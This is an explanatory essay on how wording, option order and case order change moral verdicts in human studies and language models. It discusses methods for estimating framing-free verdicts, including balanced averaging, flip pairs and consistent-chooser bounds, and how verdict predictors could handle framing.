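# Framing and order effects as a source of unstable moral verdicts

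## What it means for a moral verdict to depend on framing

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgment caused by how a case is presented rather than by its facts. Psychologists have recorded such effects in people's moral judgments for decades, and researchers have more recently found them in language models. These effects make it harder to build a system that predicts people's moral verdicts, because people may give opposite answers to the same question when it is presented differently.

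The best-known example is the disease problem, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The two psychologists asked students to imagine an outbreak that experts expect to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. They described the programmes to one group of 152 in terms of lives saved and to a separate group of 155 in terms of deaths.

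| Programme | What the students read | What happens to the 600 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 people will be saved | 200 live, 400 die | 72% |
| B | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die | 28% |
| C | 400 people will die | 200 live, 400 die | 22% |
| D | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 1/3 chance that all live, 2/3 chance that all die | 78% |

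If a programme saves 200 people out of 600, the other 400 die, so A and C have the same outcome. B and D are also the same, since both give a one-third chance that everyone lives and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies. On average the gamble saves 1/3 × 600 = 200 people, as many as the safe programme. Each group was therefore choosing only between certainty and risk, and only the wording differed between groups. Yet most people choosing between A and B preferred the safe programme, while most choosing between C and D preferred the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

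A *case* is a set of morally relevant facts. A *frame* is one way of presenting those facts and asking about them, and a *verdict* is the resulting judgment, such as "permissible" or "wrong". The *flip rate* is the share of verdicts that change when the frame changes.

Researchers disagree about whether the disease problem asks for a moral verdict. The students said which programme they would favour, and the philosopher Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, excludes the experiment from her survey of moral framing effects on the grounds that choosing a course of action is a different task from judging its moral status. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, count it as moral because other people's lives depend on the choice. Both positions are reasonable, so it helps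 to have a second set of examples in which the question is clearly a moral one.

### The trolley cases

Most of that second set is based on the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In *Switch*, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and someone can pull a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will kill one. In *Footbridge* (some experiments use the name *Push*), the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Each action kills one person and saves five. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, a review of such dilemmas, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) note that people agree to pull the switch much more easily than to push the stranger.

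A framing effect occurs when the verdict on a single case changes with how the case is presented. The difference between verdicts on Switch and Footbridge is not a framing effect, because the facts of the cases differ. In Footbridge the stranger's death is the means of saving the five, while in Switch the one worker's death is a side effect, and many philosophers think this difference matters morally.

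### Four ways to change the frame

Researchers can vary the wording of Switch, as they do with the disease problem. In *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) gave half their participants dilemmas phrased with "kill" and the other half the same dilemmas phrased with "save". Demaree-Cotton reports from that work that more people agree with pulling the switch when the text describes it as saving the five than when it describes it as killing the one, although every reader knows that five will live and one will die.

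A *case order effect* occurs when the cases a person considered beforehand change their verdict. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked roughly 1,400 people with graduate degrees, about a third of them philosophers, to rate trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2, above the neutral midpoint of 4, when it followed a case in which the agent pushes or drops someone to his death. Footbridge moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2.

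Reordering the answer options can also change a model's answer, and researchers have studied this *option order effect* closely in language models. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. It answered yes every time when told to answer "Yes or No", and 88% of the time when told to answer "No or Yes". It is hard to tell from this result alone what caused the change. Huang (2026) points out in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the answer to a yes/no question combines three things in a single token: the verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and that word's place in the printed list. A model that tends to choose the first-listed option can therefore appear to approve. Researchers usually guard against this by asking in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026)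 does with pairs of wrongs that a model has to compare.

*Perspective* means whose point of view the text takes, and whether it presents the person judging as the agent or as an onlooker. Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz tested its effect on judgments about the Switch case. In their experiment, which Demaree-Cotton tabulates, 65% of participants called it permissible to kill one person to save five when the person at the switch was "you", and 90% did when it was "John".

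Moral verdicts that are stable under one of these changes may not be stable under another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model that changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs when researchers reversed the options on highly ambiguous moral scenarios. After training in which the model rewarded its own moral arguments, that figure fell to 6.6%, but the share of posts in which it accepted the framing in a user's account rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

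### Changes with no frame behind them

*Repeat noise* is the share of verdicts that change when a judge answers the identical question again. A flip rate means little without this figure, because some verdicts change even when the presentation stays the same.

People's moral verdicts can vary considerably even when the same question is repeated. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 participants over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison around 6–20% of the time, more often when the considerations pulled in opposite directions. The layout was also reshuffled each time to stop people from remembering the comparisons, so some of these changes may be framing effects. The figure depends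 heavily on what counts as a change. *How stable are moral judgments* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2022) summarises a study of sacrificial dilemmas with about a week between waves, in which 49% of ratings shifted at least a little but only 14% met a stricter test for a revision.

Not every changed answer is noise. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some participants, while explaining their reasons, changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. These changes seem more like the result of further thought than mistakes.

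Language models also have repeat noise, partly because they pick their words with some randomness. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put the same everyday dilemmas to four models three times each. The three verdicts were not unanimous on about 4% to 13% of dilemmas, averaging 8.3%. When the researchers then made trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, 7.5% of verdicts flipped, about equally in both directions. Repeat noise could account for flips at that rate, so they give no reason to think the edits affected the verdicts. Noise can also drift over time. Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same trolley prompt on two dates nine days apart, and the share of yes answers fell from 30% to 14%.

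Noise can also hide a real effect. Suppose a judge answers "permissible" with probability *p* under one frame and *q* under another, independently each time. Two answers under the same frame disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), and the average of these is the repeat noise. Two answers under different frames disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which is the flip rate. The flip rate exceeds the repeat noise by (*p* − *q*)². If a change of frame lowers the probability of "permissible" from 90% to 70%, the flip rate is 34%, only 4 percentage points above the repeat noise of 30%. Readers of flip rates should therefore also check the share of each verdict under each frame.

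### Who sees which frame

Tversky and Kahneman used a *between-subjects* design, in which each student saw one version and the effect is a difference between groups. Most of the research uses this design. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, gathered 109 articles on gain and loss framing. Of these, 86 used between-subjects designs and 19 used *within-subjects* designs, in which the same people see both frames.

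A between-subjects experiment doesn't show how many individuals would choose differently under another framing. In the disease problem, 22% of people chose the safe programme under the "die" wording and 72% under the other. If the "die" wording only ever pushes people toward the gamble, half of them would change their choice between wordings. But if it pushes some people the opposite way, their changes partly cancel out the others in the totals, and as many as 94% could change their choice. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue on related grounds that between-subjects experiments alone cannot show how far framing undermines the reliability of moral judgment.

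Showing everyone both frames has its own drawback, since the first can influence the answer to the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave each participant one problem in "saved" wording and a similar one in "die" wording. Answers to the second problem were closer to the answers that the opposite wording got when it came first. Seeing cases side by side can even reverse how people rank them. In *Moral preference reversals*, people who rated two killings separately thought it worse to kill one person directly and save many than to kill one indirectly and save a few, while people who rated them side by side thought the reverse. Language models are easier to study in this one respect, because a researcher can send each frame as a fresh request, as Huang does, so that earlier frames don't affect later answers.

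### What a verdict predictor has to do about it

A *verdict predictor* is a system that takes a described case and outputs the moral verdict that people would give, or the one they should accept. Keswani and colleagues built simple ones that learned from a participant's past kidney choices to predict further choices. When a participant's answers had changed, they faced the question of whether the system should match the earlier answer, the later one, an average, or something else. Framing raises the same question even when no time passes between the answers.

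If a developer doesn't decide how to handle framing, the training data will settle it by accident. Suppose a developer trains a predictor on answers to the disease problem. If the data contains only the "saved" version, the predictor will learn that 72% of people favour the safe programme. If the developer pools the two versions in equal numbers and discards the wording, it will learn 47%; with four "saved" answers for every "die" answer, it will learn 62%. Each figure depends on the mix of wordings in the data as well as on the case itself. A predictor that reads the full text, as a language model does, may learn to give each user the answer that matches their phrasing, without mentioning the other answer.

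So the developer has to choose among three main outputs. A *framing-invariant estimate* gives one answer per case however the user phrases it. If the method is a plain average, for example, the answer is that 47% of people favour the safe programme. A *framing-conditional answer* gives a separate figure for each framing, with 72% favouring the safe programme when they read about lives saved and 22% when they read about deaths. The third option is a statement that the choice between the safe programme and the gamble has no settled answer.

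Which of these makes sense depends on why the verdict reversed. The reversal may reflect an error. McDonald and colleagues reason that if two frames are equivalent and the verdicts under them contradict each other, at least one verdict is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. This is a problem for a predictor, because the contradiction shows that something needs correcting but not in which direction.

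The frame may also have changed the question. The psychologist David Mandel argues that readers may take "200 people will be saved" in A to mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" in C to mean at least 400. On that reading A is better than C, and someone who picks A in one version and D in the other is not being inconsistent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their own results, because answers changed with the order of the problems even though the wording stayed the same, and their experts presumably knew that the numbers were exact. The explanation fits some other results better. GPT-4o-mini almost never said yes when Himmelreich asked whether he should push the man in Footbridge, but said yes 92% of the time when he asked whether pushing was morally permissible. An act can be permissible even if nobody should advise it. Demaree-Cotton makes a similar point about "you"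 and "John", since people know things about their own motives and abilities that they do not know about John's, and some of those things may bear on the verdict.

The last diagnosis is *indeterminacy*, which means that a case has no determinately correct verdict, rather than one nobody has found yet. The disease problem is at least a candidate, since both programmes save 200 people on average and it is not obvious that morality requires a particular attitude to risk. But indeterminacy could explain only why there is no correct verdict to keep people's judgments stable. Explaining why the word "die" leads many more people toward the gamble than away from it would still require an account of how people make the judgment.

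## The case for a single estimate with framing removed

If the correctness of a verdict depends only on the case, then two framings of the same case have the same correct verdict, and any gap between someone's answers to them is measurement error. If a bathroom scale's reading depended on which foot stepped on first, we wouldn't want it to display both weights. Proponents of a single estimate think a verdict predictor should likewise remove the effect of framing and give one answer per case.

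The legal scholar Goldin makes a version of this argument about choices in *Which Way to Nudge* (2015). Suppose that people always choose what they prefer, and that someone chooses x under one frame and y under another. Her first choice shows that she prefers x. The frame doesn't affect her preference, so she must still prefer x under the second frame, yet she chose y. This contradicts the assumption that people always choose what they prefer, so at least one of her choices was a mistake. The same reasoning applies to moral verdicts if "prefers x" is replaced with "holds, on balance, that x is right".

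This argument works only if there is something the answers can be wrong about, either a correct verdict on the case or a view that the person keeps when the wording changes. Contradictory answers don't prove that either exists.

A single answer is also desirable for a practical reason, because if the answer depends on the frame, whoever words the question has some control over it. In the disease problem, an official who wanted public backing for the safe programme could ask about lives saved and truthfully report that 72% support it, while an opponent could ask about deaths and truthfully report that 78% reject it. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, notes that many scholars take framing effects as evidence that elites can manipulate citizens' preferences. McDonald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who could change a patient's decision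 by quoting the survival rate rather than the mortality rate.

Verdict predictors make it easier to get a preferred answer through framing, because the person asking usually writes the question and can freely reword it until the answer suits them. An estimate that ignores the wording prevents this.

### Averaging over balanced frames

The simplest way to get a single estimate is to average the results from different frames. A developer picks a set of frames, assigns people to them at random, calculates the share giving each verdict under each frame, and takes the mean of those shares. For the disease problem, this gives (72% + 22%) / 2 = 47% for the safe programme. Each frame gets equal weight, even if one collected more answers than another. Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I say depends on how you ask*, recommend mixing frames when researchers aggregate survey answers about attitudes.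 A predictor could do this for every query by rewriting the user's question in each frame and returning the mean prediction.

The 47% is the chance that a randomly chosen person picks the safe programme when a coin toss decides the wording. Goldin and Reck (2016), in *Framing Effects in Survey Research*, show that this pooled figure is a biased estimate of what people think. The published version, *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* (2018), says more bluntly that pooling "generally does not identify a useful parameter".

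The bias is easy to derive. Suppose a share *c* of people answer the same way whatever the wording, a share *s* of those people choose the safe programme, and everyone else follows the wording. The followers choose the safe programme under one frame and the gamble under the other, so each of them adds half a vote to each side:

average = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) / 2

Randomising the wording gives a result between 50% and *s*, the share of people with a steady view who are in favour, unless everyone is steady or the steady people split evenly. The error is small when opinion is close to even, but it could decide a referendum that needs a two-thirds majority. If 80% of the voters with a steady view support the proposal but half the electorate follows the wording, randomising produces a vote of 65%, and the proposal fails.

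Averaging can also make inconsistent judgments look like a coherent ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* tested five models on pairs of wrongs in 12 sets of vignettes, covering six levels of severity with each pair presented in two orders. Averaged over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a coherent ranking of wrongs, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of those models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Some variation between sets is reasonable, since a judge may rank mild wrongs differently from severe ones. But reversing the order alone changed the ranking or made it incoherent in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one comparison, the wrong ranked worst fell to second from last.

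### Flip pairs

Huang uses the same two rates to separate a judge's stance from the pull of the frame. A flip pair is two versions of a question that pose the same decision and differ in one respect. Pick one of the options, and let *p*₊ be the rate at which people endorse it under the frame that favours it and *p*₋ the rate under the opposed frame. Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

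The stance *z* runs from −1, when everyone rejects the option under both frames, to +1, when everyone endorses it under both. For the safe programme, *z* = 0.72 + 0.22 − 1 = −0.06 and *b* = 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50. Respondents leaned slightly toward the gamble overall, and the wording shifted endorsement of the safe programme by 50 percentage points.

This works because the two definitions can be rearranged as *p*₊ = (1 + *z* + *b*) / 2 and *p*₋ = (1 + *z* − *b*) / 2. The frame adds *b*/2 to one rate and subtracts it from the other, so adding the rates cancels the pull and subtracting them cancels the stance. *z* is just the average on a different scale, since 2 × 0.47 − 1 = −0.06. A flip pair is therefore not an independent check on the average, and any bias in one is also in the other. But a flip pair also gives *b*, which a plain average does not measure. A case that got 47% under both frames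 would have the same average as the disease problem, but a pull of zero instead of 0.50.

Both rates have to refer to the same option. In the disease problem, 72% chose the safe programme in one version and 78% chose the gamble in the other. Combining those two figures gives *z* = 0.50 and *b* = −0.06 instead of the correct *z* = −0.06 and *b* = 0.50, which makes a large framing effect look like a firm moral stance. This mistake is easier to make with questions such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", where *yes* to one matches *no* to the other.

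Those questions raise a further difficulty, because people can decline to approve of something without opposing it. If 40% of people approve of an act, 30% oppose it and 30% do neither, and all of them answer honestly and consistently, then 40% will say yes to "approve" and 70% will say no to "oppose". The formula then gives *b* = −0.30, a sizeable framing effect, even though nobody has changed their mind. Huang's analysis treats not approving as the same as opposing. Other moral words aren't interchangeable either. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) put 15 vignettes to people using "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", because they were concerned that such differences make studies hard to compare. An act can be wrong without being blameworthy, for instance when the agent had no way of knowing the harm it would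 do.

The arithmetic also treats the two frames as pushing equally hard in percentage points, which can't be right near the ends of the scale. If 95% of people endorse an act already, no wording can add more than 5 points. Huang therefore also fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve:

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*)

Here θ is the judge's stance, *m* is the push from the frame, *s* sets how gradually answers pass from no to yes, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Huang fits the curve to language models, but it can also roughly describe shares of people. It changes the estimate for the disease problem only from 47% to 46%, but it matters more for interpreting *b*. The push that moves the disease problem by 50 points would move a case with 95% underlying support by only about 12, between 98% and 86%. So a small *b* may mean only that the case was lopsided, and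 a developer who tested a predictor on easy cases would conclude that framing barely affected it.

### Counting only the people who would not switch

Averaging splits the switchers evenly between the two sides. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, leave them out instead, and their method works even when each person answers only once and nobody can tell which individuals would have switched. In the working-paper version, Goldin and Reck (2018) rely on four assumptions:

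- The frame doesn't change what people prefer. Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season is a reason to want one or the other.
- Which frame a person sees has nothing to do with their views. Random assignment guarantees this.
- People who would choose the same option under both frames prefer that option.
- The frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Goldin and Reck call this frame monotonicity.

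In the disease problem, the "saved" wording draws people toward the safe programme and the "die" wording draws them toward the gamble. If neither wording has the opposite effect on anyone, the 22% who chose the safe programme under the "die" wording would also have chosen it under the "saved" wording, and the 28% who chose the gamble under the "saved" wording would also have chosen it under the "die" wording. The remaining 50% would switch. Among people who would choose the same option under both wordings, 22 / (22 + 28) = 44% prefer the safe programme.

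These steps lean heavily on monotonicity. Some people might do the reverse of the crowd, perhaps because the word "die" makes them cling to the programme that rules out 600 deaths. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers. A defier who happened to see the "die" wording looks exactly like someone who always chooses safe, and one who saw the "saved" wording looks like someone who always gambles. Each percentage point of defiers therefore takes a point away from both consistent groups:

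| Defiers | Safe in both frames | Gamble in both frames | Follow the wording | All who switch | Share of consistent choosers preferring safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22% | 28% | 50% | 50% | 44% |
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| 22% | 0% | 6% | 72% | 94% | 0% |

At most 22% of participants can be defiers, because only 22% chose safe under the "die" wording. The share who switch therefore lies between 50% and 94%, and the share of consistent choosers who prefer the safe programme is at most 44%. Any defiers would make the estimated split more even than the true one, so even someone who rejects monotonicity can conclude from these figures that the consistent choosers, however few, lean toward the gamble.

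The lean is only weakly supported, though, because each version had only about 150 respondents. Treating them as random samples gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 52% for the average, and roughly 34% to 54% for the consistent choosers. Neither interval rules out an even split. The experiment gives much firmer evidence about the effect of the wording, with an interval of about 40 to 60 percentage points.

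Repeat noise causes a deeper problem, because the formula gives an estimate even when nobody has a settled view. Suppose everyone is identical and chooses at random each time, picking the safe programme with probability 72% under one wording and 22% under the other. The formula would still return 44%. About 38% of these people would give the same answer to both versions by luck, and asking them again would produce a different group of "consistent choosers". A developer would have to repeat the identical question to the same people to find out whether the consistent group is real.

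### Whether consistent choosers speak for everyone else

Even if the 44% is right, it describes half of the people at most. If monotonicity holds, the share of the whole population who would prefer the safe programme with the framing removed is

22% + 50% × *x*

where *x* is the share of switchers who really prefer it. Nothing in the data fixes *x*, so the answer could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. Without monotonicity the range widens to between 0% and 94%. Goldin and Reck point out a startling consequence of allowing defiers: most people could choose one option under both frames while most people prefer the other.

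The 44% applies to the whole population only if whether people choose consistently is unrelated to which option they prefer. Goldin doubts that this usually holds, since experience, education and income plausibly affect both. In his hypothetical example, two-thirds of a sandwich shop's customers pick the same free fruit wherever the baskets stand, and 70% of them prefer apples. Only 40% of the remaining customers, whose choice depends on the position of the baskets, prefer apples. The figure for all customers is therefore 60%, and a shop that relied only on the consistent customers would overestimate how many of the others prefer apples.

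Data on pensions support this doubt. Goldin and Reck used records from a large American firm that switched in 1998 from asking new employees to join its pension plan to enrolling them unless they declined. Enrolment was 49.1% under the old rule and 85.9% under the new one. By the formula, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol. But groups with fewer consistent employees also had weaker preferences for enrolling, and the best paid were far more consistent than the worst paid. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 70.9% of the inconsistent employees and 75% of all employees preferred to enrol. A different model, in which people stay with the default when they have little at stake, gives 56.1% and 69.2% respectively. The plain average of the two enrolment rates is 67.5%. All these estimates are above half, so the choice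 of method matters much more for how many employees prefer to enrol than for whether most do.

How much framing affects a person's verdict probably depends on their moral views. Someone who thinks the two disease programmes are about equally good has little reason to resist the wording, while someone with a firm rule against gambling with lives will pick the safe programme whatever the wording. If so, an estimate based only on consistent choosers overrepresents people with firm rules and excludes many who saw the force of both sides, even though their views belong in an estimate of what people think about a hard case.

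One way to learn about the switchers directly is to find what Goldin calls a revelatory frame, a presentation under which people choose what they really prefer. For the disease problem, it might be a version stating that under the safe programme 200 people will live *and* 400 will die. If 40% chose the safe programme in that version, then 22% + 50% × *x* = 40%, where *x* is the share of switchers who prefer the safe programme, so *x* is 36%. But that version has to state one outcome first, and the order may affect people's choices too. Goldin warns that attempts to remove a bias can hide it instead.

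Researchers can also change how easily a frame sways people and see what those who become consistent choose. In a hypothetical example from Goldin and Reck, 40% of customers share their data when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out, so 75% choose consistently under both defaults. A change in conditions, such as less time pressure, then moves those rates to 45% and 50%, which makes 95% consistent. The newly consistent customers are 20% of the total, made up of 5% who share their data and 15% who do not. Only 25% of this group prefer sharing, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. The method works only if the change makes people more consistent without altering what they prefer. That is a reasonable assumption for privacy settings, but extra time to think about a moral question might well change someone's view.

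### Which frames to include

All three methods require somebody to choose the set of frames. If the set for the disease problem had two "saved" wordings that drew the same responses and one "die" wording, the average would rise from 47% to (72% + 72% + 22%) / 3 = 55%, and the majority preference would switch. Whoever chooses the frames can therefore steer the average too. Equal weights look natural when two wordings mirror each other, as "saved" and "die" do, but much less natural for other kinds of framing.

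Case order, for example, moved the rating for Switch in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came later. The mean of the two is 3.7, on the good side of the midpoint. But one could argue that only the first rating should count, because no earlier case could have influenced it. One could also argue for counting only the later rating, because people judge Switch more carefully once they have something to compare it with.

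The same problem is sharper in *Moral preference reversals*, where rankings reverse between separate and side-by-side ratings. The invariance argument shows that the two rankings can't both be correct, but it gives no reason to think the truth lies halfway between them.

Balancing also does not correct errors that both frames share. If people undervalue the victims in a dilemma because of where the victims come from, they may do so whether the text talks about saving or dying. Their answers will then be consistent, so all three methods will count the prejudice as their view. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method recovers preferences only when the observed framing effect is the sole source of mistakes, and Huang calls balance necessary but not sufficient for a similar reason.

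### How defenders reply

Defenders of a single estimate can accept that the list of frames is partly arbitrary and still prefer a fixed list to none. A developer can publish the frames and their weights before collecting any answers, and critics can rerun the estimate with other weights to see whether the majority answer changes. A user who rewords a question until the answer suits them leaves no such record. Publishing the list is a good reply to the worry about steering, although it moves the power to steer from users to developers and helps only if someone checks.

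They can also point out that people often treat their own inconsistency as a mistake. In a survey of 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, researchers showed the students where their choices conflicted and let them reconsider (Benjamin 2020). On average, the revised choices fit almost all of the standard axioms of rational choice better than the original ones. If the students had simply wanted different things under different descriptions, they would have had no reason to revise. Still, some may have revised to look sensible in front of a researcher, and investing is not a moral question.

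There is some evidence that balancing recovers something real in language models. Huang found that the balanced stance *z* agreed closely with the same models' free-text answers, with a median correlation of 0.87.

The wide bounds are harder to answer. A defender of a single number for the disease problem can offer 47% or 44%, but the share of people who would favour the safe programme with the framing removed could be anywhere from 22% to 72%. Goldin and Reck mention one possible reply, that inconsistent people have no preference on the matter that anyone needs to respect. On that view, 44% is the whole answer. But it leaves out at least half of the respondents, so a predictor that took this route should report the size of that group along with the 44%.

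A more modest option is to report the stance together with the pull, *z* = −0.06 with *b* = 0.50, so that users can see how much the wording matters. But users can calculate the two original rates, 72% and 22%, from these numbers. Reporting both therefore gives the same information as reporting a separate answer for each frame, and the remaining dispute is whether −0.06 should be called the answer.

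## The case for a separate answer under each framing

Using a single number for the disease problem assumes that both groups of students judged the same thing. People who favour separate answers doubt this. They think 72% and 22% are good answers to two different questions that look alike, and that the average is not a good answer to either.

### What a speaker's wording gives away

Two descriptions are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is, as with "the cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty". In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that responding differently to two such descriptions is irrational only if they are also *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can infer nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one description over the other.

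Speakers rarely choose a framing at random. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, describe an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When the rolls came out three black and three white, 83% of the people whose die had a single black side reported the number of blacks, compared with 36% of those whose die was mostly black. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected.

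A listener can work backwards from this habit. Suppose she thinks either die equally likely, and then hears "black three times out of six". The probability that the die has only one black side rises to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36) = 70%. If she hears "white three times out of six", it falls to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64) = 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, yet they justify different beliefs about the die. In general, if "A" and "B" are the two wordings and C is a fact the listener cares about,

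if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

The same inference applies to more familiar framing effects. People like ground beef better when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that shoppers take the first label to mean that beef is usually less lean.

There is good evidence that such inferences can produce framing effects. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, describe an experiment about a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60%". People valued him more under the "made" wording. A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and guessed lower after reading "made". A third group all read that he made 40% *and* missed 60%, which removed the difference in wording, but each also saw a guess from the second group.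 They valued him more when the guess came from someone who had read "made". The effect was much smaller among people who knew basketball well and so had less need to guess.

Listeners also seem to consider whether they can trust the hint. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 participants, in which framing effects shrank when the speaker and listener competed instead of collaborating.

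Suppose people are judging whether a surgeon may offer a risky operation, and some read "85% of patients survive" while others read "15% of patients die". If the first group infers that the operation is unusually safe and the second that it is unusually dangerous, they have pictured different operations, and their verdicts can reasonably differ. But the obvious remedy is to include the usual survival rate in the description, which leaves readers much less to infer from the wording. Separate answers would be a fallback for when nobody knows that rate.

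It is less clear that any of this explains the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people full descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the safe programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If speakers are evenly divided, a committee member who hears "200 people will be saved" can infer a 63% chance that the speaker favours the safe programme, and one who hears "400 people will die" can infer a 27% chance. However, most participants described the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people are saved and a chance that 600 die. Tversky and Kahneman used one kind of wording for both programmes, so a listener may not be able to draw the same inferences from their descriptions. McKenzie and colleagues accept that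 the relevance of leaked information to such problems is not well established.

Verdict predictors also have a problem of their own, because the wording of a case comes from the user. It reveals what the user already thinks, which is usually poor evidence about the case. A patient, by contrast, can reasonably take a hint from a doctor's wording, because the doctor knows more. A predictor that treated the user's wording as good evidence would return users' own opinions to them as verdicts.

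### Whether "200" means exactly 200

Mandel suggests that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's motives for choosing a wording. If so, as the research-methods blog Data Colada explains, the framing effect should vanish when the text says "exactly 200".

Other researchers have removed the ambiguity and still found framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues point out that similar reversals occur in gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a guaranteed sum as a minimum. But they also report that the psychologist Anton Kühberger eliminated the effect by describing the safe programme in full, as saving 200 people and not saving the other 400. That description rules out the "at least" reading, but it also puts the good and bad outcomes side by side, so it is unclear which change mattered.

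Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that answers moved closer to an even split when a problem came second, even though its wording was unchanged. The "at least" reading is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but it could be part of it. Someone who has just read the opposite wording may notice that the numbers are meant to be exact, or may try to match their previous answer, and either would bring the second set of answers closer together. In any case, Mandel's point leads to the same remedy as the surgeon example. If readers misunderstood the numbers, a developer should write "exactly" into the case before asking anyone to judge it.

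### Order and the demand for consistency

Case order effects need another explanation, since the text of the case doesn't change. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood observe that most experiments collect a verdict after each case, so a later verdict may differ because the person has learned something from an earlier case. They reserve the term "genuine ordering effects" for differences that researchers measure after people have seen all the cases.

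*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) examines in detail Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell's suggestion about what people learn. Someone who has just condemned pushing the stranger in Footbridge comes to Switch, where the agent again kills one person to save five. If they can't find a morally relevant difference, they have to accept the inconsistency or change one of the verdicts. Kumar and Campbell call this *consistency reasoning*, and it is an ordinary form of moral argument. On their account, people rate Switch as worse after Footbridge because they have noticed a reason that people who see Switch first haven't considered.

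The alternative is that disapproval lingers. In *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, Wiegmann and Okan (2012) investigated what about Footbridge affects later verdicts. In their version, the trolley threatens three workers, and participants rated their agreement with the action from 1 to 6. Agreement with pulling the switch averaged 4.0 when people saw that case alone and 3.3 when they saw Footbridge first. Reading an upsetting story about incest, or about parents who neglected their baby to play a video game, made no difference, so a bad mood is probably not the cause.

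In another of their experiments, some people first judged a version of Footbridge in which pushing the stranger saves nobody. Their agreement with pulling the switch averaged 4.3, barely below the 4.4 among people who saw Switch alone. If disapproval merely lingered, killing someone for nothing should have lowered agreement at least as much as killing someone to save three. Consistency reasoning explains the result better. People can easily say why a pointless killing differs from Switch, so condemning one doesn't commit them to condemning the other.

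But Wiegmann and Okan also describe a pattern that consistency reasoning explains less well. People who disapproved of one action almost always disapproved of the next, but approving of one action did not make people approve of another that they normally reject. If people just wanted to treat like cases alike, approving of Switch should have made them more lenient about Footbridge. To get people thinking about saving the greater number, Wiegmann and Okan even put a case before Switch in which the agent has to choose between rescuing three people and rescuing one, but it had no effect on people's verdicts.

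The asymmetry doesn't prove that people are unreasonable. Someone may be much surer that pushing is wrong than that pulling the switch is permissible, and when two beliefs conflict it makes sense to give up the weaker one. But this is only a possible explanation. Rehren and Blunden object that Kumar and Campbell give no direct evidence for it and that other researchers have proposed rival explanations, such as that people carry over the causal structure of the first case when they think about the second. They add that the shifts are small. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, seeing a Footbridge-type case first moved the average rating of Switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale.

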